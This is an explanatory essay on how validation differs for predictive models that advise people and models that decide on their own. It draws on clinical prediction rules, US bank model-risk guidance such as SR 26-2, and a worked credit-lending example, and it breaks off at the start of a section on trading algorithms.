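# Models that inform decisions and models that make them: what validation each needs

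## Advising, deciding and what validation has to show

A predictive model turns information about a case into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient will die within a year. It may be a short statistical formula or a large machine-learning system. Banks, hospitals, insurers and governments use such models in two ways. An advisory model sends its output to a person, who should weigh it with other information before deciding. A decision-making model triggers the action without a person deciding the individual case.

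The same formula can be used to advise on a decision or to make it. Validation is the independent checking that a model is sound and performs well enough for a stated use, so it has to cover the model's role as well as its formula. The stakes, which bank guidance covers as materiality, also matter, but high stakes do not determine whether a model advises or decides.

### One score, two uses

Nigam Shah's team at Stanford built a model that estimates which hospital inpatients are likely to die within twelve months. The team wanted to find patients who might benefit from advance care planning, a conversation about what to expect and what the patient would want if incapacitated. *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes how the team then examined whether the model was worth using.

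The model outputs only a probability. For that to lead to a conversation, the hospital has to specify an action and a threshold, the probability at or above which it acts. The model, threshold and action together make up the decision rule.

Suppose the threshold is 28% and an inpatient scores 35%. In an advisory use, the 35% appears in the patient's record and the ward doctor decides what to do. The doctor may know that the patient had this conversation last month. In a decision-making use, the system books the conversation because the score is above the threshold, and nobody considers whether this patient needs it.

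In medicine, Reilly and Evans (2006) drew a related distinction between prediction rules and decision rules in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*. A prediction rule gives the clinician a probability without recommending an action. The assumption, according to Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, is that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions. A decision rule pairs the score with a recommended test or treatment. Many writers call prediction rules "assistive" and decision rules "directive". Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, give the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis as an assistive example and the Centor score for sore throat as a directive one.

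These terms do not correspond exactly to advising and deciding. A doctor can refuse a directive recommendation, so a directive rule in a doctor's hands is still an advisory model. "Decisive" is closer to deciding. Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024), in *When impact trials are not feasible*, use it for a model with a cut-off above which patients should get the intervention, often under a written protocol. Their example is a kidney failure score. A practice could refer every patient above 2% to a specialist, or its doctors could consider the score alongside age and lifestyle before referring anyone. If referrals above 2% go out automatically, the score has become a decision-making model.

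### What the usual statistics measure

Discrimination and calibration are properties of the probabilities themselves. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher probabilities to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 30% of the patients given a probability of 30% should turn out to have it.

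In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, its discrimination was 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if we pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour at random, ADNEX gives the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. They point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change this figure, because the ranking would stay the same, but a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

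Such a fault does different damage when a model advises than when it decides. A surgeon who keeps seeing 0.9% beside tumours that look plainly malignant might notice that something is wrong, but a system that automatically applied a 10% threshold would turn all of these women away.

A model has a sensitivity and specificity only once a threshold is set for its scores. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who score at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other patients who score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues say that even good statistical performance cannot show that a model should guide decisions, because it leaves out how bad each kind of error is.

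### Where the threshold comes from

The classic way of bringing the errors in is the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out in *The threshold model revisited*. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Let B be the benefit of acting when the patient has it, compared with not acting, and let H be the harm of acting when the patient does not. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. It is therefore worth acting when

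pB > (1 − p)H.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + H) > H, and the threshold is

p = H / (H + B).

The Stanford team estimated that a conversation would save about $8,400 if the patient needed it and cost about $3,300 if the patient did not. The threshold is 3,300 / (3,300 + 8,400), or about 28%. Shah said that, very roughly, the hospital breaks even if the model is right one time in three.

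The formula fits ordinary medical intuition fairly well. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. B is large for malaria because the disease can kill quickly, and H is large for chemotherapy because the treatment is toxic.

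The usual formula for the treatment threshold requires the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this condition fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a second blood clot. The threshold for the risk without treatment is then the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. In an invented example, a drug that seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots would be worth giving when the untreated risk is above 2.5%, if the patient minds both events equally.

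Patients and doctors often do not consider a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally bad. For ADNEX the usual threshold is 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (one and a half). An advisory model can accommodate this range, since each surgeon and patient can apply their own threshold to the same probability. A decision-making model applies a single ratio of harm to benefit to everybody it covers, so somebody has to choose that ratio and justify it as part of the validation. Van Calster and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats the two errors as equally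 bad.

### How a good model can make a worse team

Stand-alone performance is the model's accuracy on its own, while team performance is the accuracy of the final decisions people make using its output. A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ.

A hospital uses a model to score 1,000 inpatients, of whom 100 are ill enough to die within the year. At the chosen threshold the model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. If the model decides alone, the hospital misses the other 10.

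Now let the same model advise. Clinicians catch some of the patients whom the model missed; call that share c. They also ignore some of its correct alarms; call that share i. Both are overrides, meaning decisions that depart from what the model recommended. Of the model's 10 misses, 10(1 − c) remain, and the clinicians add 90i misses of their own. The team misses

10(1 − c) + 90i.

| Who decides | c | i | Model's misses not caught | Correct alarms ignored | Patients missed |
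|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alert but independent clinicians | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Deferential clinicians | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Distrustful clinicians | 0.2 | 0.3 | 8 | 27 | 35 |

The alert clinicians catch eight of the ten patients the model misses, but they still do slightly worse than the model alone because they ignore some of its correct alarms, which are much more common than its misses. If i is the share of correct alarms they ignore and c is the share of misses they catch, the team beats the model only when 90i is less than 10c, or i is less than c/9. For a model with 99% sensitivity, i must be less than c/99, because there are more correct alarms to ignore and fewer misses to catch.

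False alarms matter as well as misses. If the model's specificity is 80%, it also raises 180 false alarms among the 900 other patients. At Stanford's prices, the model alone then yields 90 × $8,400 less 180 × $3,300, or $162,000. If the alert clinicians dismiss half of the false alarms and start no needless conversations of their own, they reach 89 ill patients, one fewer than the model, and waste 90 conversations. That yields about $451,000. The alert clinicians do better because they override selectively, whereas the distrustful clinicians yield about $130,000 if they ignore 30% of all alarms, whether right or wrong.

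The stand-alone test determines only the 90, the 10 and the 180, so it provides none of these numbers. The values of c and i depend on the users, their workload and how the screen displays the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers both. A missing alarm can also mislead users. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes operators who fail to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm.

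Validation should also compare both teams with the clinicians' performance before they had the model. If they used to miss 30 of the 100 patients, the deferential team is a large improvement and the distrustful team is worse than having no model. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, caution that common assessment methods may overlook cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse.

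### One validated model, two results

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies of the same model in one anaesthesia department in Utrecht. The model estimates a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery so that the anaesthetist can give preventive drugs. The researchers had validated the model and adjusted it to local patients before these studies.

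The first study randomised 79 physicians, who together treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. Physicians in the intervention group used an assistive model, which showed each patient's predicted risk on the screen throughout the procedure, with no recommendation. The others worked as usual. The physicians who saw the risks gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea and vomiting than the other patients.

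The team then reintroduced the model in the same department, adding a treatment recommendation to the probability. This time prescribing changed substantially and patients did better. Interviews and a survey suggested that the probability alone had been less effective because anaesthetists usually make these decisions by intuition, and turning a percentage into a choice of drugs took effort in a busy operating theatre.

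The second study compared periods before and after the change without randomising anyone, so something else may have improved in the meantime. Of its 42 physicians, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which could have led them to prescribe more. The researchers still think it plausible that the recommendation caused the improvement, since both prescribing and outcomes changed in line with the predicted risk. If they are right, a weak model cannot fully explain the first result.

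Cowley and colleagues adapt a ladder of evidence from Reilly and Evans. Its steps are to derive a rule, validate it in one setting, validate it in several, show in one setting that using it improves care, and show the same in several. On this ladder, clinicians may trust a rule's predictions once it has been validated in varied settings, but a rule that steers treatment also needs a study of its impact. The first Utrecht study suggests that a model which only displays a probability needs an impact study too. Its probabilities were for information only, yet they changed what physicians did without helping the patients.

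A recommendation also doesn't guarantee that doctors will follow it. Wallace and colleagues describe a trial in which the Canadian CT Head Rule failed to reduce scanning in the participating emergency departments. The trial's investigators suggested that doctors who fear missing a serious injury order the scan whatever the rule recommends.

### What to test in each role

Validation of a decision-making model has to test the whole decision rule in the place where it will be used. Calibration needs particular attention, because a shift in the predicted probabilities can change the decision for patients near the threshold. The original Utrecht model had a calibration slope of 0.57 on local patients, where 1 is ideal, so its high risks were too high and its low risks too low. Re-estimating the model on local data brought the slope to 1.00. An anaesthetist could perhaps have made allowances for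 the original model's errors, but applying a fixed threshold would have selected the wrong people for treatment.

Some useful tests don't require clinicians. One is to apply the rule to old records and count the decisions it would have changed. Janse and colleagues cite a British comparison of 39,476 patients with chronic kidney disease, in which a referral threshold of 3% on the kidney failure score replaced the national guideline. The new threshold would have removed 2,386 patients from referral and added 3,483, changing about 15% of the decisions. This count does not show which patients would have been better off. Decision curve analysis goes further by weighing true alarms against false ones over a range of thresholds, much as the dollar sums above do for one threshold. It assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the treatment, which is close to true when the model decides but may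 be badly wrong when it only advises.

Input checks are also part of the rule. The Utrecht software calculated risks while the patient was already under anaesthesia, so the physician could not ask the patient for missing information. The type of surgery was often missing because the record held it only as free text, and the team had to build a way to estimate it from the surgical department. A model that acts without review needs a way to handle missing or impossible data, and this should be tested before the model is used.

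A model that makes decisions also needs a rule for handing cases over to a person. Healthcare in Europe reports a breast screening scheme in which an AI system alone reads the mammograms on which it performs at least as well as radiologists. To sort the mammograms, the system has to rate its own certainty as well as estimate the probability of cancer, because the probability is not always a good guide to certainty. Validation then has to measure how many cases the system keeps and how accurate it is on those cases.

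Finally, even an accurate model is of no benefit if no one has the capacity to carry out the decision. Shah describes the care-planning workflow as involving, say, 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours. His team simulated 500 hospital days to see how much of the benefit would remain despite staff shortages and early discharges. They found that following up half of the discharged patients as outpatients would secure 75% of the benefit.

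An advisory model needs sound statistics too, but it should be validated in use, by the people it will advise and with the display they will see. The strongest design randomises whole hospitals or groups of clinicians to work with or without the model. Randomising individual patients works poorly, because a doctor who learns from the model's predictions will apply that knowledge to patients in the comparison group. Kappen and colleagues recommend measuring both what clinicians do and how patients fare. In their trial, only measuring how patients fared revealed the problem.

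Such trials are expensive and rare. A cheaper test is to give clinicians written cases and have them decide twice, first without the score and then with it. Janse and colleagues describe a Dutch study of this kind, with 60 kidney specialists and six hypothetical offers of a donor kidney. When the specialists saw the predicted risk, they agreed with one another more often and felt more confident in their decisions. A survey cannot show whether they would have acted the same way in a hospital or whether their patients would have benefited. The increased confidence is also ambiguous, because it could reflect automation bias.

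### Records and escalation

McNair and Price (2019), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, report that careful developers of clinical AI already keep a permanent log of each output, the version of the system that produced it, and the testing that led to its release. Both advisory and decision-making models need this log. For a decision-making model, it should also record the threshold, the reasoning about harm and benefit behind it, who approved it, and the inputs in each case, because there is no clinician's note to explain what happened. For an advisory model, it should also record what the clinician saw, what he or she decided, and the reason for any override. Without those entries, nobody can estimate c or i. Users also need to know what the model leaves out. The Utrecht model, for example, took no account of expected opioid use, which raises the risk of nausea and which the anaesthetist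 would know about.

Escalation means passing a case, or a fault in the model, to someone with authority to decide the case or stop the model. When a model only advises, each case already has a clinician, so the main need is a way to report patterns across cases. If clinicians override the model more and more often, it may have drifted, and if they almost never override it, they may have stopped checking its advice. When a model makes the decisions, no one looks at individual cases, so triggers for escalation, such as a missing input, a low certainty rating or an unusual run of outcomes, have to be set before launch. Each trigger must alert a named person who has the time and authority to intervene.

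### Uses in between

Many uses fall between advising and deciding. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, classifies AI services in *CPT Appendix S* as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. It clarified these categories in May 2026. The earlier wording divides autonomous services into three levels. At level I, the system offers a diagnosis or plan, and a professional must act to implement it. At level II, the system initiates the diagnosis or plan, with an alert and an opportunity to override. At level III, the system initiates management, and a professional must act to contest it.

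A practical way to place a system on this scale is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no action follows, the model is advisory in form. If the action goes ahead, the model is making the decision, subject to a veto. The hospital should then test it as a decision-making model and test the veto as well.

However, McNair and Price note that in settings such as critical care there may be little or no time to seek further tests or check a recommendation. A clinician who must sign within seconds has little more than formal authority. The deferential team in the worked example is in a similar position. It missed 9.8 patients per thousand where the model alone missed 10, so human review prevented only 0.2 misses per thousand. A high rate of agreement does not prove that clinicians are deferring to the model, since attentive clinicians would also agree with a model that is usually right.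 Only the cases in which the model was wrong can show whether they are deferring.

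## Bank model guidance and one credit model put to three uses

American bank regulators have written about model validation since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scores. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, which covered all kinds of bank models, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

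SR 26-2 has no rule that separates models that advise from models that decide. A bank that lets a model approve loans has to work out what the change of role requires, starting from the agencies' guidance on a model's use and materiality.

### What changed in 2026

SR 11-7 attributed model risk to two causes, errors in the model and misuse of a sound model. SR 26-2 keeps that idea but has a narrower scope. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that SR 11-7 set no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are unusually numerous or complex. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document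 requests and risk tiers for AI in September.

The definition of a model is also narrower and now covers only "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that don't rest on such theory, although a simple rule can do serious harm when nobody reviews its results. The guidance still covers most machine-learning models, but the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. They consider both too new and fast-changing for this guidance.

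The guidance isn't binding. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. However, a footnote in SR 26-2 still allows action against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended test, but can if the missing test led to unsound lending.

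The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the 1997 credit-scoring guidance and the agency's examination handbook on models. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

### How SR 26-2 weighs a model

The agencies name four influences on model risk: inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use.

A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. It also depends on the quality of the inputs and on gaps in the data. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

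A model's materiality consists of its exposure and purpose. A bank judges the model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk together with its materiality. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A highly material model calls for more rigorous oversight.

The agencies do not define "use" in their guidance. The word appears in their warning that a sound model becomes risky when a bank misapplies it, and in their advice that validation should fit a model's "approach, use, and materiality". A bank could reasonably read these passages as distinguishing models that advise from models that decide. It could also read that distinction into exposure, since an output that settles a loan application is more significant to the decision than one an officer may ignore. But the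 agencies suggest measuring exposure by portfolio size, so two banks with equally large loan books could give their models the same rating even if officers decide every case at one bank and the model decides every case at the other.

A model that only informs decisions can be more material than one that makes them. A report that feeds a large bank's capital calculations triggers no individual decision, but its regulatory purpose makes it highly material. A model that automatically approves a small line of store credit may rank well below it. That ranking is a sensible guide to how much validation to do, but it doesn't determine which tests the store-credit model needs.

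### The parts of validation

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts, which it inherits from SR 11-7.

Conceptual soundness is whether the design makes sense. Validators examine the choice of method and data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. Where theory helps little, as with some machine-learning models, they may instead study which inputs drive the output or compare the model with others. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For a credit model, that means counting how many borrowers defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

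Validators also need what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts. The experts must know enough to find faults, be independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to make the developers or the business fix them. A loan officer who overrides a score doesn't provide effective challenge, because the officer corrects one case, usually without studying the model, and the model's output stays the same for the next similar case. If the bank removes the officer, it therefore still formally has effective challenge, but it loses the only person who looked at individual applicants.

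When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the agencies advise it to consider further analysis of the new use and to review its existing controls. This part of the guidance best fits a model that goes from informing decisions to making them. If a bank stops giving a score to an officer and uses it to approve applications automatically, that should count as a new use even if the formula stays the same, because the officer's review was one of the controls.

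Validation normally comes before first use. The agencies allow exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need, and suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. One such limit would be to use the model only to inform decisions, not to make them.

### Where regulators do rate autonomy

The OCC soon closed its own gap in guidance on generative and agentic AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that risk ratings may depend on the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" to the system and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

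Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists autonomy as a rating factor, along with others such as reversibility, customer impact and explainability. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest of the four illustrative tiers as covering systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Systems in the highest tier have significant autonomy and may affect customers or finances.

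The OCC's lending examples come close to distinguishing models that inform decisions from models that make them, which SR 26-2 does not do. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisioning falls in the top tier, "critical", while AI-assisted underwriting falls one tier lower, in "high". The activity is the same, and the main difference seems to be whether the model or a person decides. But the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The guidance written for ordinary statistical credit models makes no such distinction, although their automatic refusals affect applicants just as much.

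The framework also defines human oversight more strictly. It distinguishes approval before an action takes effect from monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority, and that a high volume of approvals may undermine the review. But the framework has no scoring formula, no fixed controls for each tier and no enforceable requirements. Examiners may use it, though banks need not assess themselves against it.

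Other countries differ on whether a model's autonomy should affect its risk rating. Under the UK's SS1/23, a set of principles from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), banks rate models by materiality and complexity, and human involvement is not a separate factor. The PRA does ask banks to consider model controls for complex deterministic rules that have a material bearing on decisions, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, includes autonomy among the qualitative factors in the rating. Singapore's central bank went furthest in the draft AI guidelines it issued for consultation in November 2025. Banks would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and reliance covers both the system's autonomy and the involvement of people.

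The American agencies may yet revisit the question. In April they promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules. It was still a plan in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The FDIC has since separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

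CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October regulators were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions.

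### The model in a portfolio report

Suppose a bank has a statistical model that estimates the probability of default on a one-year personal loan of $10,000. The bank earns $600 if the borrower repays and loses $5,400, after recoveries, if the borrower defaults. All figures in this example are invented.

The bank first uses the model to report on 20,000 loans it has already made. The average predicted probability of default is 4%, so the report forecasts 800 defaults and $4.32 million in losses. Managers use the forecast to set money aside.

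For this purpose the total has to be right, and errors on individual borrowers may cancel out. For example, a model might give half of 20,000 borrowers a 2% probability of default when their true risk is 6%, and give the other half 6% when their true risk is 2%. It would forecast 200 defaults in the first half and 600 in the second. The actual numbers would be the reverse, so the total would still be 800. The report would be right, but a lender who used the same model to choose borrowers would favor the riskier half.

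If the model instead ranked everyone correctly but halved every probability, the report would forecast $2.16 million in losses, half the true amount. A loan officer who only compared applicants with one another would hardly notice the error.

Validators of the report should therefore concentrate on calibration, both for the whole portfolio and for the groups that managers track separately. If defaults were independent, the total would rarely differ from 800 by more than about 55, but in a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at the same time. For testing how well the model forecasts defaults in a downturn, 20,000 loans from one prosperous year are therefore closer to a single observation than to 20,000. Validators need data from bad years, or at least a test of how the forecast changes if unemployment rises sharply.

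The documentation should state the purpose of the report, the recovery assumption behind the $5,400, and any overlay, which is an adjustment managers make to the model's output. It should also state that the bank has not validated the model for choosing borrowers. Escalation can be fairly slow. If defaults fall outside a range the bank set in advance, the model's owner takes the matter to the risk committee, which can add an overlay while the developers look for the cause.

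### The model on a loan officer's screen

The bank next shows the probability to its loan officers, who also see each applicant's file and can ask questions. The validator now has to check two things that the validation for the portfolio report did not test: how well the model ranks applicants, and whether it is calibrated for borderline cases, where officers are most likely to rely on the number.

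The bank also has to test what officers do with the score, since they might react to it in a way that doesn't improve results, as the Utrecht anaesthetists first did. It could give the score to some branches and withhold it from others, then compare their approvals, defaults and profits. SR 26-2 recommends feedback from users and analysis that supplements the model's output, but it doesn't describe a test of officer and model together.

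Suppose the bank advises its officers to approve applicants whose predicted risk is below 10%. Lenders call it a low-side override when an officer approves someone above that cutoff, and a high-side override when an officer refuses someone below it. The names refer to credit scores, where a low number means high risk. SR 11-7 told banks to analyse why overrides happen and how they turn out. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model may need rebuilding. SR 26-2 does not discuss overrides, but a bank that stopped analysing them for that reason would lose its best evidence about how the model works as advice.

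Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whose predicted risk averages 12.5%. At that rate, 25 would default and the bank would lose $30,000. Only 16 do, and the bank makes $24,000. Chance alone would produce so few defaults only about one time in thirty, so the officers may well have information that the model lacks, perhaps from a new employment contract.

The same officers refuse 300 applicants whose predicted risk averages 5%. If the model is right about these applicants, the bank has given up $90,000. If the officers spotted risks the model missed, they saved the bank money. The bank can't tell which, because it never made the loans. An override report that counts only observed defaults therefore measures how well officers approve applicants, but not how well they refuse them.

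Officers should record their reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. These records are not useful if half of them give the reason as "other." The bank should also compare overrides between officers and between groups of applicants, because officers' discretion can introduce discrimination even when the model treats applicants alike.

American lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and failing to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, the reasons must match how the lender decided. If an officer refuses someone on judgment, the reasons must be ones the officer actually considered. When an officer refuses an applicant the model rated acceptable (a high-side override), a system that automatically prints the factors that raised the model's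 estimate could therefore give the wrong reasons.

As with clinicians, the main reason to escalate is a pattern in the overrides, such as a branch that suddenly overrides the model twice as often as before or stops overriding it altogether.

### The model approving at a cutoff

Finally, the bank removes the officers and has its system approve every applicant whose predicted risk is below a cutoff. The threshold formula from medicine applies here in reverse, since the bank acts when the risk is low. A loan is worth making when

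(1 − p) × $600 > p × $5,400,

which gives p < 600 / (600 + 5,400), or 10%.

The cutoff depends on the loan's profit as well as on the model. If the bank's borrowing costs rise and a repaid loan earns only $400, the cutoff should fall to 400 / 5,800, or about 6.9%. A validator who rechecked only the model would find nothing wrong, while the bank went on making loans that lose money on average. SR 26-2 does not mention approval cutoffs, but the bank should validate the cutoff and the model together, because the rule "approve below 10%" has no meaning without the model's estimates. A bank would be mistaken to argue that the rule is simple enough to fall outside the definition of a model.

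Calibration matters most just below the cutoff. Suppose the model halves every probability, as in the earlier example. With a cutoff of 10%, the bank then approves everyone with a true risk below 20%. A borrower with a true risk of 15% costs the bank $300 on average. The average default rate among approved borrowers could still look acceptable, because most of them are much safer than those near the cutoff. Outcomes analysis therefore has to separate loans near the cutoff from the rest.

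The head of credit, or a committee with authority over lending, should approve the cutoff and sign the reasoning behind it, including the $600, the $5,400 and the range of values for which 10% remains sensible. If the model's developers chose the cutoff, they would be making a business decision about how much risk to take. Independent validators should be able to block the launch, which is what effective challenge would mean here.

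The reasons for refusal now have to come from the system itself, so the method that produces them needs validation too. If the notice lists high card balances as a reason, validators can lower the balances in a copy of the application and see whether the predicted risk falls. For generative systems, one rating factor in the OCC's framework is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such notices, according to Legal 500. In Europe, a credit score can count as a decision under data-protection law, even when another company makes the loan.

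The bank can't wait for defaults before escalating a problem, because they may take months to appear. At 200 approvals a day, a fault that surfaces after six months has affected about 36,000 loans. The bank should instead watch the inputs and the approval rate. If the system normally approves 70% of applicants and suddenly approves 90%, it should stop and alert a named person, since a data supplier may have started sending blanks in place of missed payments. The bank also needs a way to refer individual applications to officers. It could refer any file with missing or contradictory information, along with every applicant between 8% and 12%, where a small error would change the result.

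Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes similar boundaries for AI systems. The OCC suggests writing down, in terms a bank can test, which actions a system may take alone and which need approval or escalation. The OCC adds that a use approved for internal research may need further review before it becomes "decision-relevant". An ordinary credit model deserves the same treatment when its use changes from informing a report to setting a cutoff.

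### The loans the bank never made

A lender learns whether somebody would have repaid a loan only if it makes the loan, so it has no repayment outcomes for the people it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome used to train or test a model. A hospital, by contrast, can usually find out whether a patient died, whatever the model predicted.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and the system approves everyone whose predicted chance of default is below 10%. The bank doesn't know that the model overestimates the risk for applicants just above the cutoff, perhaps because many of them are young and have short credit histories.

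| Predicted risk | Applicants | Average prediction | True default rate | Does the bank see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 4,000 | 3% | 3% | Yes |
| 5% to 10% | 3,000 | 7% | 7% | Yes |
| 10% to 15% | 2,000 | 12.5% | 8% | No |
| Above 15% | 1,000 | 25% | 25% | No |

The bank makes 7,000 loans and sees 330 defaults, exactly as the model predicted, so outcomes analysis shows no error. But the bank also turns away 2,000 people on whom it would have earned an average of $120, or $240,000 in all, and those people go without credit for no good reason.

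The bank would soon notice the opposite mistake. If applicants in the 5% to 10% band defaulted at 12%, the bank would lose $360,000 on them and see 360 defaults instead of the expected 210. Wrong refusals produce no such evidence against the model, so a bank that corrects only the errors it can see will tend to become too strict.

When loan officers make the decisions, the bank gets some evidence about applicants above the cutoff, but it is hard to interpret. The 200 low-side overrides defaulted at 8% instead of the predicted 12.5%. The officers may have picked the safest people in the band, or the model may have overestimated the risk of the whole band, and the recorded outcomes fit both explanations. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, it can compare lenient officers with strict ones and learn something about the people whom only the lenient ones approve. Automatic approval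 at a fixed cutoff removes the differences between officers that make this comparison possible. SR 26-2 counts gaps in the data as part of a model's inherent risk, so on a fair reading, moving from advice to automatic decisions raises even that part of the rating, although the formula stays the same.

It also makes the model hard to replace. A rival model might be better because it would approve people whom the present one refuses, but the bank has no outcomes for those people. It can compare the two models' performance only on applicants whom the present model approved. SR 26-2 suggests benchmarking against other models as one check on a design, but here benchmarking would show where the models disagree without showing which is right.

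Lenders have several partial remedies. Reject inference uses the behavior of approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants with similar records would have behaved. It assumes that the two groups are alike in everything the records leave out, which lenders can't check from their own data. Lenders can also buy credit-bureau data on refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. These data show how those applicants actually repaid, but the other loan may have had different terms, and applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who didn't.

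The most direct remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants above the cutoff. In the example, 100 loans in the 10% to 15% band would be too few, because the observed default rate could easily miss the true one by three percentage points or more. With 400 loans the typical error falls to about 1.5 points, which is small enough to tell 8% from 12.5% fairly reliably. If the model is right, the test costs the bank an average of $150 a loan, or $60,000 in total. If the true rate is 8%, the test loans earn $48,000 and the bank learns that it should lend to the whole band. A default also damages the borrower's credit record, which is a good reason to keep the test close to the cutoff and leave out applicants in the riskiest band.

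## Trading algorithms that place orders without a person

A trading firm has much less time to notice a faulty model than a bank whose credit model makes 200 approvals a day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

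Regulators make firms limit trading algorithms in advance. The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

### Suggesting a trade and sending the order

Suppose a program calculates that a share is cheap. The program is an advisory model if it alerts a trader, who decides whether to buy, how many shares and at what price, and then places the order. If it instead works out the order and sends it to the exchange, it is a decision-making model.

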